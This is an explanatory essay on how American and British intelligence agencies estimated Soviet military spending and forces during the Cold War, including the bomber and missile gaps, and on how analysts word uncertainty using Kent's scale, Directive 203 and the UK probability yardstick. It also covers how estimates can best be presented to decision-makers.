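In 1978, the CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* put spending at 35 to 40 billion roubles in 1967 and 53 to 58 billion in 1977, in constant 1970 prices, and long-term growth at 4 to 5% a year. Even if the true figure was at the top of the range for 1967 and the bottom for 1977, spending grew by almost 3% a year.

The analysts also expected growth to dip slightly for two or three years as some missile, submarine and aircraft programmes ended, then return to its old rate in the early 1980s, when new weapons would arrive. They saw no sign that economic trouble was changing Soviet defence policy.

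In fact, growth in Soviet military spending had already slowed. In 1983, Noren writes, the CIA announced that Soviet spending on weapons had been flat since 1976 and that total military spending had grown much more slowly than it had thought. Its analysts had reported growth of 4 to 5% for years. Their work was careful. A 1981 study drew on more than 40 research projects and concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to support everything the Soviet forces already had under way. Senior people in the CIA and the Pentagon resisted the 1983 finding, which came during President Reagan's military build-up.

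The CIA's outside panel explained that analysts had little information about Soviet military spending in the latest two or three years, so they filled the gaps with forecasts. They later revised these figures heavily, but made only slight changes to figures for years at least three or four years in the past. The panel concluded that nobody could use the estimates to tell whether the Soviet military budget was growing faster than the economy in the current year.

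The panel also could not tell whether the flat line meant that Soviet leaders had decided to hold weapons purchases steady or that they were having trouble getting the weapons they had paid for. The analysts counted weapons when they were delivered and valued them at 1970 prices. If Soviet factories were using more labour and steel each year to produce the same number of tanks, measured spending would stay flat while the real cost rose. It was therefore much safer to say that deliveries had stopped growing than that the effort behind them had.

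### Dollars or roubles?

To compare two countries' spending, analysts have to use one set of prices for both. The choice affects the answer because each country tends to buy more of what is cheap at home. Suppose that the United States has 2 million soldiers and 2,000 aircraft, and the Soviet Union has 4 million soldiers and 1,000 aircraft. In the United States a soldier costs $20,000 a year and an aircraft $20 million. In the Soviet Union a soldier costs 2,000 roubles and an aircraft 8 million. These invented numbers give:

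| Prices used | American forces | Soviet forces | Soviet ÷ American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 80 billion | 100 billion | 1.25 |
| Roubles | 20 billion | 16 billion | 0.8 |

The Soviet Union can appear to spend more than the United States on its military when both forces are priced in dollars, and less when both are priced in roubles, even if neither calculation contains a mistake. American prices make the large Soviet army look expensive, and Soviet prices make the American air force look expensive.

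American agencies usually published the comparison in dollars. As early as November 1957, in a *National Intelligence Estimate* that the State Department has since published, they judged that Soviet defence spending was already about equal to American spending in dollar terms, though the Soviet economy was only about 40% as large. (A National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, is a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies.)

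The economist Franklyn Holzman, a prominent critic of pricing Soviet forces in dollars, argued that it exaggerated how far the Soviet Union was outspending the United States. The CIA responded by pricing American forces in roubles as well. It found that the Soviet-to-American spending ratio in roubles differed from the ratio in dollars by less than 15 to 20%. If that is right, a Soviet lead of more than 25% in dollars would still be a lead in roubles, but a smaller one might not be.

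The outside panel called the academic criticism legitimate because the CIA, by not publishing the rouble ratio, exaggerated how far Soviet defence spending exceeded American spending. But it also thought that the CIA's rouble calculation, which relied heavily on judgement, had greatly weakened the objection. The gap between the two ratios was smaller for defence than for other parts of the economy, probably because both countries chose their forces for military reasons and paid less attention to cost.

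Critics objected in particular to pricing Soviet soldiers at American wages. The panel replied that a rise in American pay increases the dollar cost of both armies and so hardly affects the comparison. That is true only if pay makes up a similar share of both totals. In the invented example, doubling the American wage would raise the ratio of Soviet to American costs from 1.25 to 1.5, because the Soviet Union has twice as many soldiers. The CIA's figures gave the panel better evidence, since the ratio for pay changed less between dollars and roubles than the ratios for weapons or maintenance.

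These totals show what each country added or used in a year, not its military strength, which depends on weapons bought over many years and on how they have aged. The panel found that officials often ignored this distinction, and that people who wanted a larger American military budget liked to quote the dollar gap. Becker (1980), in *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure*, blamed the controversy partly on the results' influence on American military spending, along with Soviet secrecy and the CIA's reluctance to reveal its sources.

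### The bomber gap

In 1954 American observers first saw the Bison, a Soviet heavy bomber that seemed nearly as capable as the American B-52. The following year the Soviet Union put on a deceptive display at its Aviation Day. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reports that analysts later blamed this display for the "bomber gap".

From 1955 to 1957, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, it never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as refuelling tankers. The agencies had little information about current production, and they assumed that Soviet planners would want the kind of bomber force Americans would want in their place. The same assumption led them to expect 850 tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force then had no experience of refuelling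 in flight. It eventually acquired about 70 tankers.

The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections, then used photographs from U-2 spy planes to study Soviet aircraft factories. By 1958 the fear of a bomber gap had gone. The November 1957 estimate had already lowered the forecast for mid-1960 to between 400 and 600 heavy bombers and tankers, and called any such figure "highly tentative". Even the low end of that range was twice the size of the actual force.

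### The missile gap

In estimates from 1954 to early 1957, American analysts expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October, the American agencies changed the expected date to 1958 or 1959 and began to forecast a large force. Garthoff, whose history compares the forecasts with what happened, calls the reaction "somewhat panicked".

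| Date of forecast | Forecaster | ICBM launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | National estimate | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | National estimate | up to 700 by mid-1963 | about 209 |
| December 1960 | Air Force | up to 950 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 | National estimate | up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |

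The agencies disagreed more over time. Air Force intelligence always gave the highest estimates, and those of the State Department and the Joint Staff were not far below. The CIA took what Garthoff calls a "high middle position", while the Army and Navy forecast much smaller forces and came closest to the truth.

Much of the argument was about why the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it. Analysts at the CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical problems. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that by late 1959 he and his colleagues were convinced there was no crash programme. From around then, the agencies could no longer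 agree on a single estimate.

The August 1960 forecast in the table shows that re-examining old evidence did not solve the problem. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, since published by the State Department, the agencies reported an "extensive re-examination" of everything they knew about Soviet ICBM production and deployment, but they still allowed for a force more than three times too large.

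New evidence, especially satellite photographs taken during 1961, settled the matter. In September the agencies sharply cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had only four, because its leaders had decided to wait for a better missile before deploying more than a handful of the first, very bulky one. Within weeks of the September estimate, American officials were saying publicly, and with growing confidence, that the United States was stronger.

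Air Force intelligence also warned in December 1960 of a critical 24 months in which Soviet leaders might use their lead to make the United States choose between war and backing down. A crisis did come within that time, over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But Garthoff attributes it to Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, and it was the Soviet Union that backed down.

### Why the forecasts were so high

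Many of the missile numbers began as estimates of Soviet capacity. In another *National Intelligence Estimate* that the State Department has published, the analysts worked out how quickly the Soviet Union could put "arbitrarily-selected quantities" of ICBMs into service. This was a reasonable exercise, but it produced an upper limit. That limit would be a forecast only if Soviet leaders wanted to build as fast as they could, and the analysts had almost no evidence of their intentions.

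They filled the gap partly by calculating how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would need for various strategic purposes, as the State Department's published text of the 1959 estimate shows. They also used the United States as a model. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) cites the historian Lawrence Freedman's finding that predictions of 500 Soviet delivery vehicles a year came from extrapolating American economic capacity. The Soviet economy was weaker, and Soviet leaders decided that about 200 ICBMs would be enough to deter an attack.

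The CIA's economists tested such forecasts by asking what they would require of the economy. Noren writes that when the agencies drafted an estimate of Soviet and Chinese air defences, the economists objected that the projected numbers of fighters and missiles were unrealistically high. Building them would have slowed the growth of heavy industry and required a far larger electronics industry than anyone believed the two countries would have. The break-even error raises the same sort of question.

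Caution also pushed the numbers up. Garthoff describes a belief among intelligence officers that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. An officer who thinks this way will lean towards the high end on missile production, test results and Soviet intentions. These errors then multiply, as the four factors of 2 did in the warhead example.

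The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that inflated threats also benefited the Air Force as an institution and the Democrats as a party. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* recounts how John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and his later presidential campaign. Such interests help explain why the Air Force's estimate was so far above those of the other services. They explain less about the State Department's estimate, which was nearly as high even though the department bought no missiles.

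Soviet leaders also tried hard to look strong. The agencies observed in 1963 that Moscow had made heavy use of an image of superiority until the American announcements of late 1961 badly damaged it.

### The missiles that analysts missed

American analysts did not exaggerate everything. While they were forecasting hundreds of ICBMs that did not exist, they were underestimating the shorter-range missiles that the Soviet Union was aiming at Europe and Asia. Garthoff gives the level at which each successive estimate expected this force to stop growing:

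| Date of estimate | Expected number of launchers |
|---|---|
| February and December 1960 | 250 |
| June 1961 | 275–300 |
| September 1961 | 350–450 |
| July 1962 | 550–650 |
| March 1963 | 700–750 |

The force reached 709. In a single document in September 1961, the agencies sharply cut their count of ICBMs and raised their forecast for shorter-range missiles. They had made a similar mistake with medium bombers, which they expected to level off at about 700 by 1958. By 1960 there were more than twice as many.

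Garthoff attributes most of this to mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival sees the world as you do. American planners thought mainly about intercontinental war and regarded Europe and Asia as peripheral. Those were the main theatres for Soviet planners, who had American nuclear forces stationed close to their borders. Around 1960, an analyst might have had a fairly reasonable estimate of the total number of Soviet missiles but been badly wrong about how many there were of each type.

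In the 1960s the analysts began to underestimate ICBMs as well. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* says that their forecasts were now too low by about as many launchers as they had been too high in the 1950s. The Soviet force was much bigger by then, so the error was a far smaller percentage of it. Suppose the error was 500 launchers in each case. When the Soviet Union had 4, a forecast of about 500 was more than 100 times the actual number. When it had 1,450, as it did in 1971, a forecast of 950 would have been too low by about a third.

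How serious the underestimates were therefore depends on the measure. In the 1970s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American forecasts had been systematically too low, disputing the common view that analysts always exaggerate the Soviet threat. Counting launchers supports him, and that measure makes sense for anyone who has to defend against each one. The ratio matters more for deciding who is ahead, and by that standard the missile gap was a much worse failure. Even the judgement of a single forecast can depend on the year considered. The Air Force's forecast of 1,450 Soviet ICBMs for 1966 was far too high for that year, but the Soviet Union reached that number five years later.

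The CIA history attributes the low forecasts to a failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States. Satellites could photograph construction but not the leaders' willingness to sacrifice, so analysts forecast the near future better than several years ahead. In March 1963 the agencies explained that programmes already under way would largely determine the Soviet force until about mid-1964. New decisions could change it after that, but signs of them would probably not be visible for another year or more.

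### Where the errors cancelled

The spending estimates for 1967 to 1977 came close to meeting the conditions for a reliable trend. The analysts used the same 1970 prices throughout, so a price that was too low was too low in every year. According to Noren's figures, the agency had spending rising from 29 billion roubles in 1970 to 34 billion in 1975 before the revision, or 3.2% a year. Afterwards, the middle of its range rose from 45 to 57.5 billion, or 5% a year. The revision raised the level by more than half but growth by less than two percentage points. Growth would not have changed if the analysts had underpriced everything equally.

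The agency's judgements about shares of defence spending were wrong because it had underpriced weapons far more than pay. Its revision multiplied the estimated cost of weapons and construction by 3.8 but total defence spending by only 1.9, so their share doubled from 20 to 40%. The estimated burden of defence on the Soviet economy changed for a similar reason, because the agency almost doubled its figure for defence without doubling its figure for the economy.

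After 1976, analysts were no longer comparing estimates made in the same way. The estimate for the earlier year rested mostly on observation, while the latest one rested partly on a forecast that growth would continue, so the error in the forecast did not cancel out. The change they were trying to detect was also much smaller. At 4% a year, spending rises by 48% in ten years but by only 12% in three, and an error in the estimates for a few large weapons programmes could hide a change of that size or make one appear where there was none.

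The missile gap met none of the conditions. American officials knew the size of their own force, so any error in the Soviet number produced an equal error in the estimated gap. The Soviet number was a forecast of decisions that nobody in Washington could see, and by June 1961 the CIA had not confirmed any launch sites outside the test range. Officials should also have taken the services' disagreement as a warning that only a large estimated Soviet lead would be reliable. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1964 was more than twice as high as the national estimate made six months later. The highest forecast for 1961 was 125 times the actual number.

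American estimates of the size of the Soviet armed forces missed a rise of some 2 million people and a fall of nearly the same size. During the early and middle 1950s, analysts put the total at between 4 and 4.5 million every year. In retrospect, Garthoff writes, the real number climbed from less than 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53 and then fell back to around 4 million. The analysts were probably right that the army had about 175 divisions, but they knew much less about how many soldiers each one contained, so they could miss changes in that number. When they looked harder in 1960, they found that the average division had only about half the strength they had assumed.

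## How do intelligence agencies word an uncertain estimate?

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". This was the key judgement of a National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 29-51. A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds.

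Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so they disagreed on whether an attack was more likely than not.

### Kent's scale

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, tried to fix the problem. Their first rule was that analysts should use "possible" only for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they cannot estimate. In a race between ten horses, it is possible that any of them will win, even one with three legs, so the word doesn't indicate the odds. Analysts should therefore never add an adjective to it, as in "serious possibility," because that implies an estimate of the odds.

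For everything else, Kent and Foster wanted words with agreed odds. They began with eleven phrases and gave each a number, but soon saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept only five levels:

| Term | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
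| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent accepted synonyms, so "likely" and "we believe" also meant about 75%. "We believe it is likely" could therefore be read as 75% of 75%, or only 56%. Kent thought readers should ignore "we believe" there and go by "likely". He also saw that words for low probabilities could mislead, because a reader may dismiss anything called "improbable", although a 30% chance of something grave deserves attention.

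A few offices pinned the chart to the wall, and some people wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it. Kent called his more serious opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought he was giving language a bogus precision. They liked phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" because these let a writer hint at odds he could not defend if asked. Kent considered that fudging, but he admitted the poets had one good point, that many readers are poets too and will not notice how carefully a writer has chosen between "probable" and "almost certain". Rank was another obstacle, since nobody could tell a CIA director that the revision he had just written used a forbidden word. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for winning over colleagues one at a time.

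The "mathematicians", Kent's name for analysts who wanted words like "probable" to stand for numerical odds, also disagreed among themselves. Photo-interpreters called a site "probable" when the evidence for its function was strong and other functions looked quite doubtful, which Kent would have called "almost certain". If the CIA's list of 105 "confirmed and probable" Soviet missile sites used the word as the photo-interpreters did, very few of the probable sites should have been mistakes, whereas on Kent's scale about a quarter of them would have been.

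### Wark's survey

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which appeared directly after Kent's article in 1964, tested how far people in government agreed on the meaning of such words. Wark received replies from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 officials on policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts assigned a percentage to each of 41 expressions or marked it as unsuitable for one. The officials answered a simplified version with fewer expressions. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of replies fell within 10 percentage points of the most common answer, and 16 of the expressions met that standard.

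Analysts and policy officials largely agreed on what the words on Kent's scale meant. The most common answer for "probably" was 75% among analysts and 70% among policy officials, and about nine in ten of each group gave an answer close to their group's figure. For "almost certainly", 99% of analysts were within 10 points of 90%. Analysts agreed much less on "serious possibility", which was not on the scale. Only 49% came close to the most common answer, 60%, and the replies had two separate peaks.

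"Possibly" also failed, with 53% of analysts placing it near 50%. That figure may overstate the agreement, because Wark recorded a range as its midpoint. Anyone who thought, like Kent, that the word covers everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%. Policy officials tended to give lower numbers than analysts. For "highly likely", analysts gave 90% and officials gave 80%.

The survey was informal, and Wark suspected that many people who disliked the idea had not returned the form. But of the 303 people who returned it, only one thought that none of the expressions could be given a number.

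Words for amounts fared much worse. Wark asked respondents to choose a range for each one, and large minorities refused:

| Word | Most common answer | Respondents who rejected the question |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 2–4 | 28% |
| Several | 2–5 | 27% |
| Many | 10–1,000 | 40% |
| Considerable | 10–100 | 47% |
| Limited (portion) | 2–10% | 30% |
| Substantial (portion) | 20–50% | 36% |

"Few" and "several" overlap almost completely. "Many" can mean amounts that differ by a factor of 100, so it would describe the Soviet Union's 209 intercontinental missile launchers in 1964 and also a force nearly five times as large. A word like "probably" can be useful because probabilities only run from 0 to 100%, and a band of 20 points covers a fifth of that scale. Amounts have no upper limit, so an analyst needs a number to describe one.

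### The present rules

Kent's idea eventually became policy. After the attacks of September 2001 and the 2002 estimate that wrongly credited Iraq with weapons of mass destruction, Congress required American agencies to express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, sets the current rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British equivalent, the probability yardstick. According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed an early version in the 2000s.

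| American terms | Chance | British term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
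| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The two scales differ most around the middle. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one, and the two phrases would probably give a minister quite different impressions. The British term also breaks Kent's rule against adjectives, although a published range now defines it. Unlike the American scale, the British one has gaps between its bands, so a British analyst who thinks something has a 77% chance must round it up or down.

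Both countries prefer words to bare percentages. The UK government explains that analysts rarely base their judgements on quantitative data, so a number like 55% would look too precise. It used academic research to choose terms and give them ranges close to what an average reader would take them to mean.

The American scale was still current in 2026. ODNI's later amendments to the directive that contains it concern annual training and the official who handles complaints about analysis. ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency instructs its analysts to follow the directive in new guidance on judging an enemy's resolve.

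It is less clear how closely analysts keep to the scale. Dhami (2018) found that they expressed uncertainty in many different ways, did not use all the official phrases, and might use some phrases differently from how the rules advise. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst claims to have written or edited thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the framework, and proposes four bands instead of seven. But the analyst also notes that colleagues often wrote "likely" and "unlikely", which are both on the official scale, so the complaint seems to be that they used these words without thinking about the percentages.

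### What does "confidence" mean?

American analysts must also explain how sound the basis for a major judgement is. If they use a confidence level, such as "high confidence", they must not put it in the same sentence as the likelihood of an event. According to a 2019 paper by NIU, the American intelligence agencies' own university, this rule arose because senior readers complained that they could not follow sentences containing both. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, therefore ordered analysts to separate the two in the President's Daily Brief and some other reports, and ODNI included the rule in the 2015 directive.

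NIU found that the agencies had kept revising their guidance without settling what confidence levels convey, and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from.

NIU considers it nonsensical to say "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow", its invented example, and then state low confidence in that judgement. Yet the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, did much the same when he briefed President George W. Bush in 2007. Hayden was virtually certain that a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but he reported low confidence because his analysts could not find the other parts, such as a plant for extracting the nuclear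 material. Bush decided not to attack, since his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat.

Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use the Syrian case to argue that "confidence" has at least three meanings, and that agencies should keep them apart:

- **Reliability of the available evidence** is how far a judgement depends on facts about the case instead of prior assumptions. A doctor may be sure that a patient does not have a rare disease simply because hardly anyone has it. Another may be equally sure after a long series of tests. Only the second has reliable evidence.
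- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how much informed people could disagree. Climate scientists run detailed simulations, but those who use different models can reach quite different results, so reliable evidence does not always narrow this range.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is how much the analyst expects the judgement to change with further work. Nobody has much evidence about whether the United States and China will be at war by 2030, and opinions vary widely. Yet a few more weeks of study would hardly change an analyst's answer, so in this sense confidence is high.

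Hayden's pairing makes sense under the first meaning. He was nearly certain because he knew what the Syrian government was like and what a hidden reactor is usually for, but he had little direct evidence of a weapons programme.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that governments have to justify causing harm, and for that they need evidence and some agreement among experts. They accept that this doesn't change the expected value of a decision. In standard decision theory, an estimated probability of 60% counts the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. The third meaning affects timing. The Syrian reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so there was little harm in waiting for more information, whereas by spring 2011 officials had run out of ways to learn who was living in the compound at Abbottabad where they suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding.

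All three meanings of "confidence" apply to estimates of amounts. Opinion on Huawei's chip production in 2025 ranged at least from 200,000 to 805,000, and new information in a single news story raised Zakaria's estimate of smuggled chips by 30%. A reader who sees only "moderate confidence" beside a number cannot tell whether the sources are poor, the experts disagree or a better figure is expected.

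### Reporting an amount

NIU found that analysts in the 1950s and 1960s used "confidence" in a simpler sense, to mean the margin of error in an estimated number. A 1953 paper on Soviet production statistics, for instance, proposed recasting each estimate to show how much confidence it deserved. Directive 203 and the British yardstick have scales for the likelihood that a statement is true, but neither has a rule for reporting a quantity that may be off by a factor of four.

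An amount is awkward for such a scale because the analyst must first turn it into a statement, and there are many to choose from. Take the earlier estimate that country B has 1,200 warheads, with a 90% range from 300 to 4,800. On the same assumptions, it supports all of these:

| Statement about B | Chance that it is true | American term |
|---|---|---|
| It has more than 250 warheads | 97% | Almost certain |
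| It has more than 500 | 85% | Very likely |
| It has more than 1,000 | 59% | Likely |
| It has more than 1,500 | 40% | Unlikely |
| It has more than 3,000 | 14% | Very unlikely |
| It has 1,200, give or take 10% | 9% | Very unlikely |

An analyst who writes that B "very likely has more than 500 warheads" and one who writes that B "is unlikely to have more than 1,500" may hold the same view, but the second makes B sound weaker. In the last row, the best single figure is "very unlikely" to be right, even with a margin of 10%. An analyst who writes that B "likely has 1,200 warheads" has therefore either misused the scale or left out a much wider margin.

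One way agencies report an amount is to give a range. In September 1961, for example, American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 missile launchers. The true number was four. Unless analysts say how often they expect the true number to fall outside their ranges, a reader cannot judge whether a miss like this was bad luck or a sign that the range was too narrow.

Agencies can also give a minimum, such as the Pentagon's figure of more than 100 loaded Chinese silos. A minimum suits evidence from sightings, because analysts can report what they have found without guessing what they have missed. But it sets no upper limit, so "more than 100" would be correct whether there were 101 silos or 300.

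An estimate worded as a maximum can be correct and still mislead. A 1957 forecast allowed for up to 500 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. The actual number was four, which was within the forecast, but the forecast still helped create the belief in a missile gap.

Estimates of stocks need dates because stocks change. A forecast usually gives a year, while a count is only as recent as its evidence. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gives one date for the whole report, 14 March 2026. The analysts stopped taking in information on that date, but some of their evidence may be much older.

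Officials may also give a direction without a figure, as when they announced in late 1961 that the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union. That judgement was sound whether the Soviet Union had four launchers or 25.

Readers often insist on a number anyway. Kent describes a planner who wants the number, type and performance of China's long-range missiles in mid-1970, six years ahead. When the analysts reply that nobody can estimate this, the planner says he will have to ask people who know far less. The analysts give in, but they call the result "intelligence assumptions for planning", admit where the evidence ends and offer ranges instead of single figures. They once had to divide an imagined stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They printed a caution in red across the tables because they feared someone would separate them from the warnings in the text.

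### One estimate in four wordings

Suppose American analysts have found 125 missile sites in the country Kent called the Blanks, and think each site has 4 launchers, for a total of 500. They believe this total is correct to within a factor of 2.5. The United States has 1,000 launchers. The analysts could report this in four ways.

**"The Blanks have 500 launchers."** A reader can put this figure straight into a plan or a budget. The sentence also implies a comfortable two-to-one American lead. It doesn't show that the figure could be far off, or that there is about a one in nine chance that the Blanks are ahead.

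**"The Blanks have between 200 and 1,250 launchers (90% range)."** Now the reader can see how little the analysts know, and a planner who must prepare for a bad case has a number to use. But the top of the range is above 1,000, so some readers will conclude that nobody knows who is ahead, which is too pessimistic. Others will take the midpoint, 725, as the best estimate, although the range is lopsided and the analysts' middle estimate is still 500.

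**"The Blanks very likely have fewer launchers than the United States."** This tells the reader who is ahead, and "very likely" is the correct American term for an 89% chance. However, it doesn't indicate the size of the lead. The same sentence would fit a lead of 10% that analysts knew to within 13%, or a tenfold lead that they knew only to within a factor of 21. It also doesn't help someone decide how many interceptors to buy.

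"The Blanks very likely have fewer launchers than the 1,000 in the United States. Our best estimate is 500, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,250. They would be ahead only if they had more than twice as many as we think, for example 250 sites instead of 125." These three sentences give the reader the direction, the range and how large an error would erase the US lead. A sceptical reader can ask whether the analysts could have missed 125 sites, or whether each site might hold 8 launchers instead of 4. Smaller errors would be enough if the analysts underestimated both numbers, since 177 sites with 5.7 launchers each would also total about 1,000.

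Under Directive 203, the analysts would then have to state their confidence in a separate sentence. Giving the reasons for their confidence level would be more useful than writing only "We have moderate confidence." They could write that they have photographed only part of the country, that two agencies disagree about the number of launchers per site, and that flights planned for the spring could change the estimate. An official who can postpone a decision until the summer would then have a good reason to do so.

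## Do figures, ranges or words serve decision-makers better?

In March 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, piece together the discussion from journalists' accounts. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people seemed to settle on about 80%, though some went as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama reportedly complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". He concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

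The advisers had stated their odds, as Kent wanted analysts to do, and the president still could not tell what to make of them.

### Turning a range of probabilities into one number

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama could have combined all these numbers into one. If 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in another, and you draw from one without knowing which it is, your chance of drawing a red marble is the average of the two, 60%. An official who hears that bin Laden is either 40% or 80% likely to be in the compound, and finds both figures equally believable, is in the same position and should act as if the chance were 60%. If the higher figure seems twice as believable as the lower one, the combined figure is 67%.

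This works because a decision about a raid uses the probability, p, in only one way:

value of a raid = p × value if he is there + (1 − p) × value if he is not

If an official has to decide now and has no reason to favour either end of a range of probabilities, only the average of the range matters to the decision. Ranges of 50 to 70% and 20 to 100% both average 60%, so they call for the same decision.

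The four estimates (40, 60, 80 and 95%) average 69%, well above the president's 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that he either leaned towards the low estimates out of caution or defaulted to 50/50, as people often do when a question is complicated. They would have given the lowest estimate less weight than the others, because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to doubt the evidence. In their view, the analysts should have weighed the estimates themselves, since they knew the evidence and each other much better than the president did.

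Averaging can go wrong if the analysts have seen different evidence. In an example from the same article, two analysts both start by thinking a country has a 5% chance of attacking its neighbour this year. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises her estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40%. The average is 35%, but anyone who knew both facts should think an attack more likely than either analyst does. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the chance is about 84%. This was less of a problem in the Abbottabad case because, according to Morell, everyone was looking at the same intelligence.

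The single number also leaves out whether it is worth waiting for more information. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report this separately. Their invented examples all start with a 70% chance that bin Laden is in Abbottabad. In one, analysts have exhausted their sources, and further study might move the estimate to 60% or 80%. In another, there is a 35% chance of learning within a month that he is definitely there and a 15% chance of learning that he definitely is not. The president has a much better reason to wait in the second case.

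### Why a stock is different

Friedman and Zeckhauser limit the argument to yes-or-no questions, and it does not extend to the size of a stockpile. They write that it would be inappropriate to condense a range of possible outcomes, such as the number of nuclear weapons another state has, into a single figure.

Bin Laden was either in the compound or not, so one probability covered both possibilities. A stock can have thousands of possible sizes, and an official may care much more about some of them than others. Take country B again, with an estimated 1,200 warheads. Country A wants to buy one interceptor for each of them. If being one interceptor short costs A three times as much as having one too many, A should keep buying until the chance of a shortage falls to one in four. If a shortage is nine times as costly, A should buy until the chance falls to one in ten. The best purchase then depends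 on how well the analysts know B's total:

| 90% range for B's warheads | Shortage and surplus equally costly | Shortage 3 times as costly | Shortage 9 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 800 to 1,800 | 1,200 | 1,420 | 1,650 |
| 300 to 4,800 | 1,200 | 2,120 | 3,530 |

The point figure is enough only in the first row and the first column of figures. In the bottom right cell, an official with only the point figure would buy about a third of the interceptors that A needs.

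Even when a decision needs only one number, the right one may not be the median of 1,200. If A offers B a million dollars for each warhead that B dismantles, A should expect to pay about 1.7 billion dollars under the widest range, because that range's long upper tail pulls the mean above the median.

The table is also relevant to the American intelligence officers who raised their missile forecasts because they thought an underestimate was more dangerous than an overestimate. They were right that a buyer should allow for that difference in risk. But if the analysts pad the estimate and the buyer then adds a margin, the country pays for the same caution twice. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that caution should affect the choice of what to do, not the estimate of probability.

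A directional judgement is different because it answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether A has more warheads than B. If two equally credible analysts with the same evidence put the chance that A is ahead at 98% and 80%, an official can act on the average, 89%. That probability already reflects the width of the range, since a wider range makes the same estimated lead less likely to be real.

### The case for numbers and the case against

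People who want analysts to give numerical probabilities argue that words hide disagreement. On the current American scale, "likely" covers 55 to 80%. Morell and the officials at 80% could all have reported that bin Laden was "likely" to be in Abbottabad, and the president would not have known that their estimates differed.

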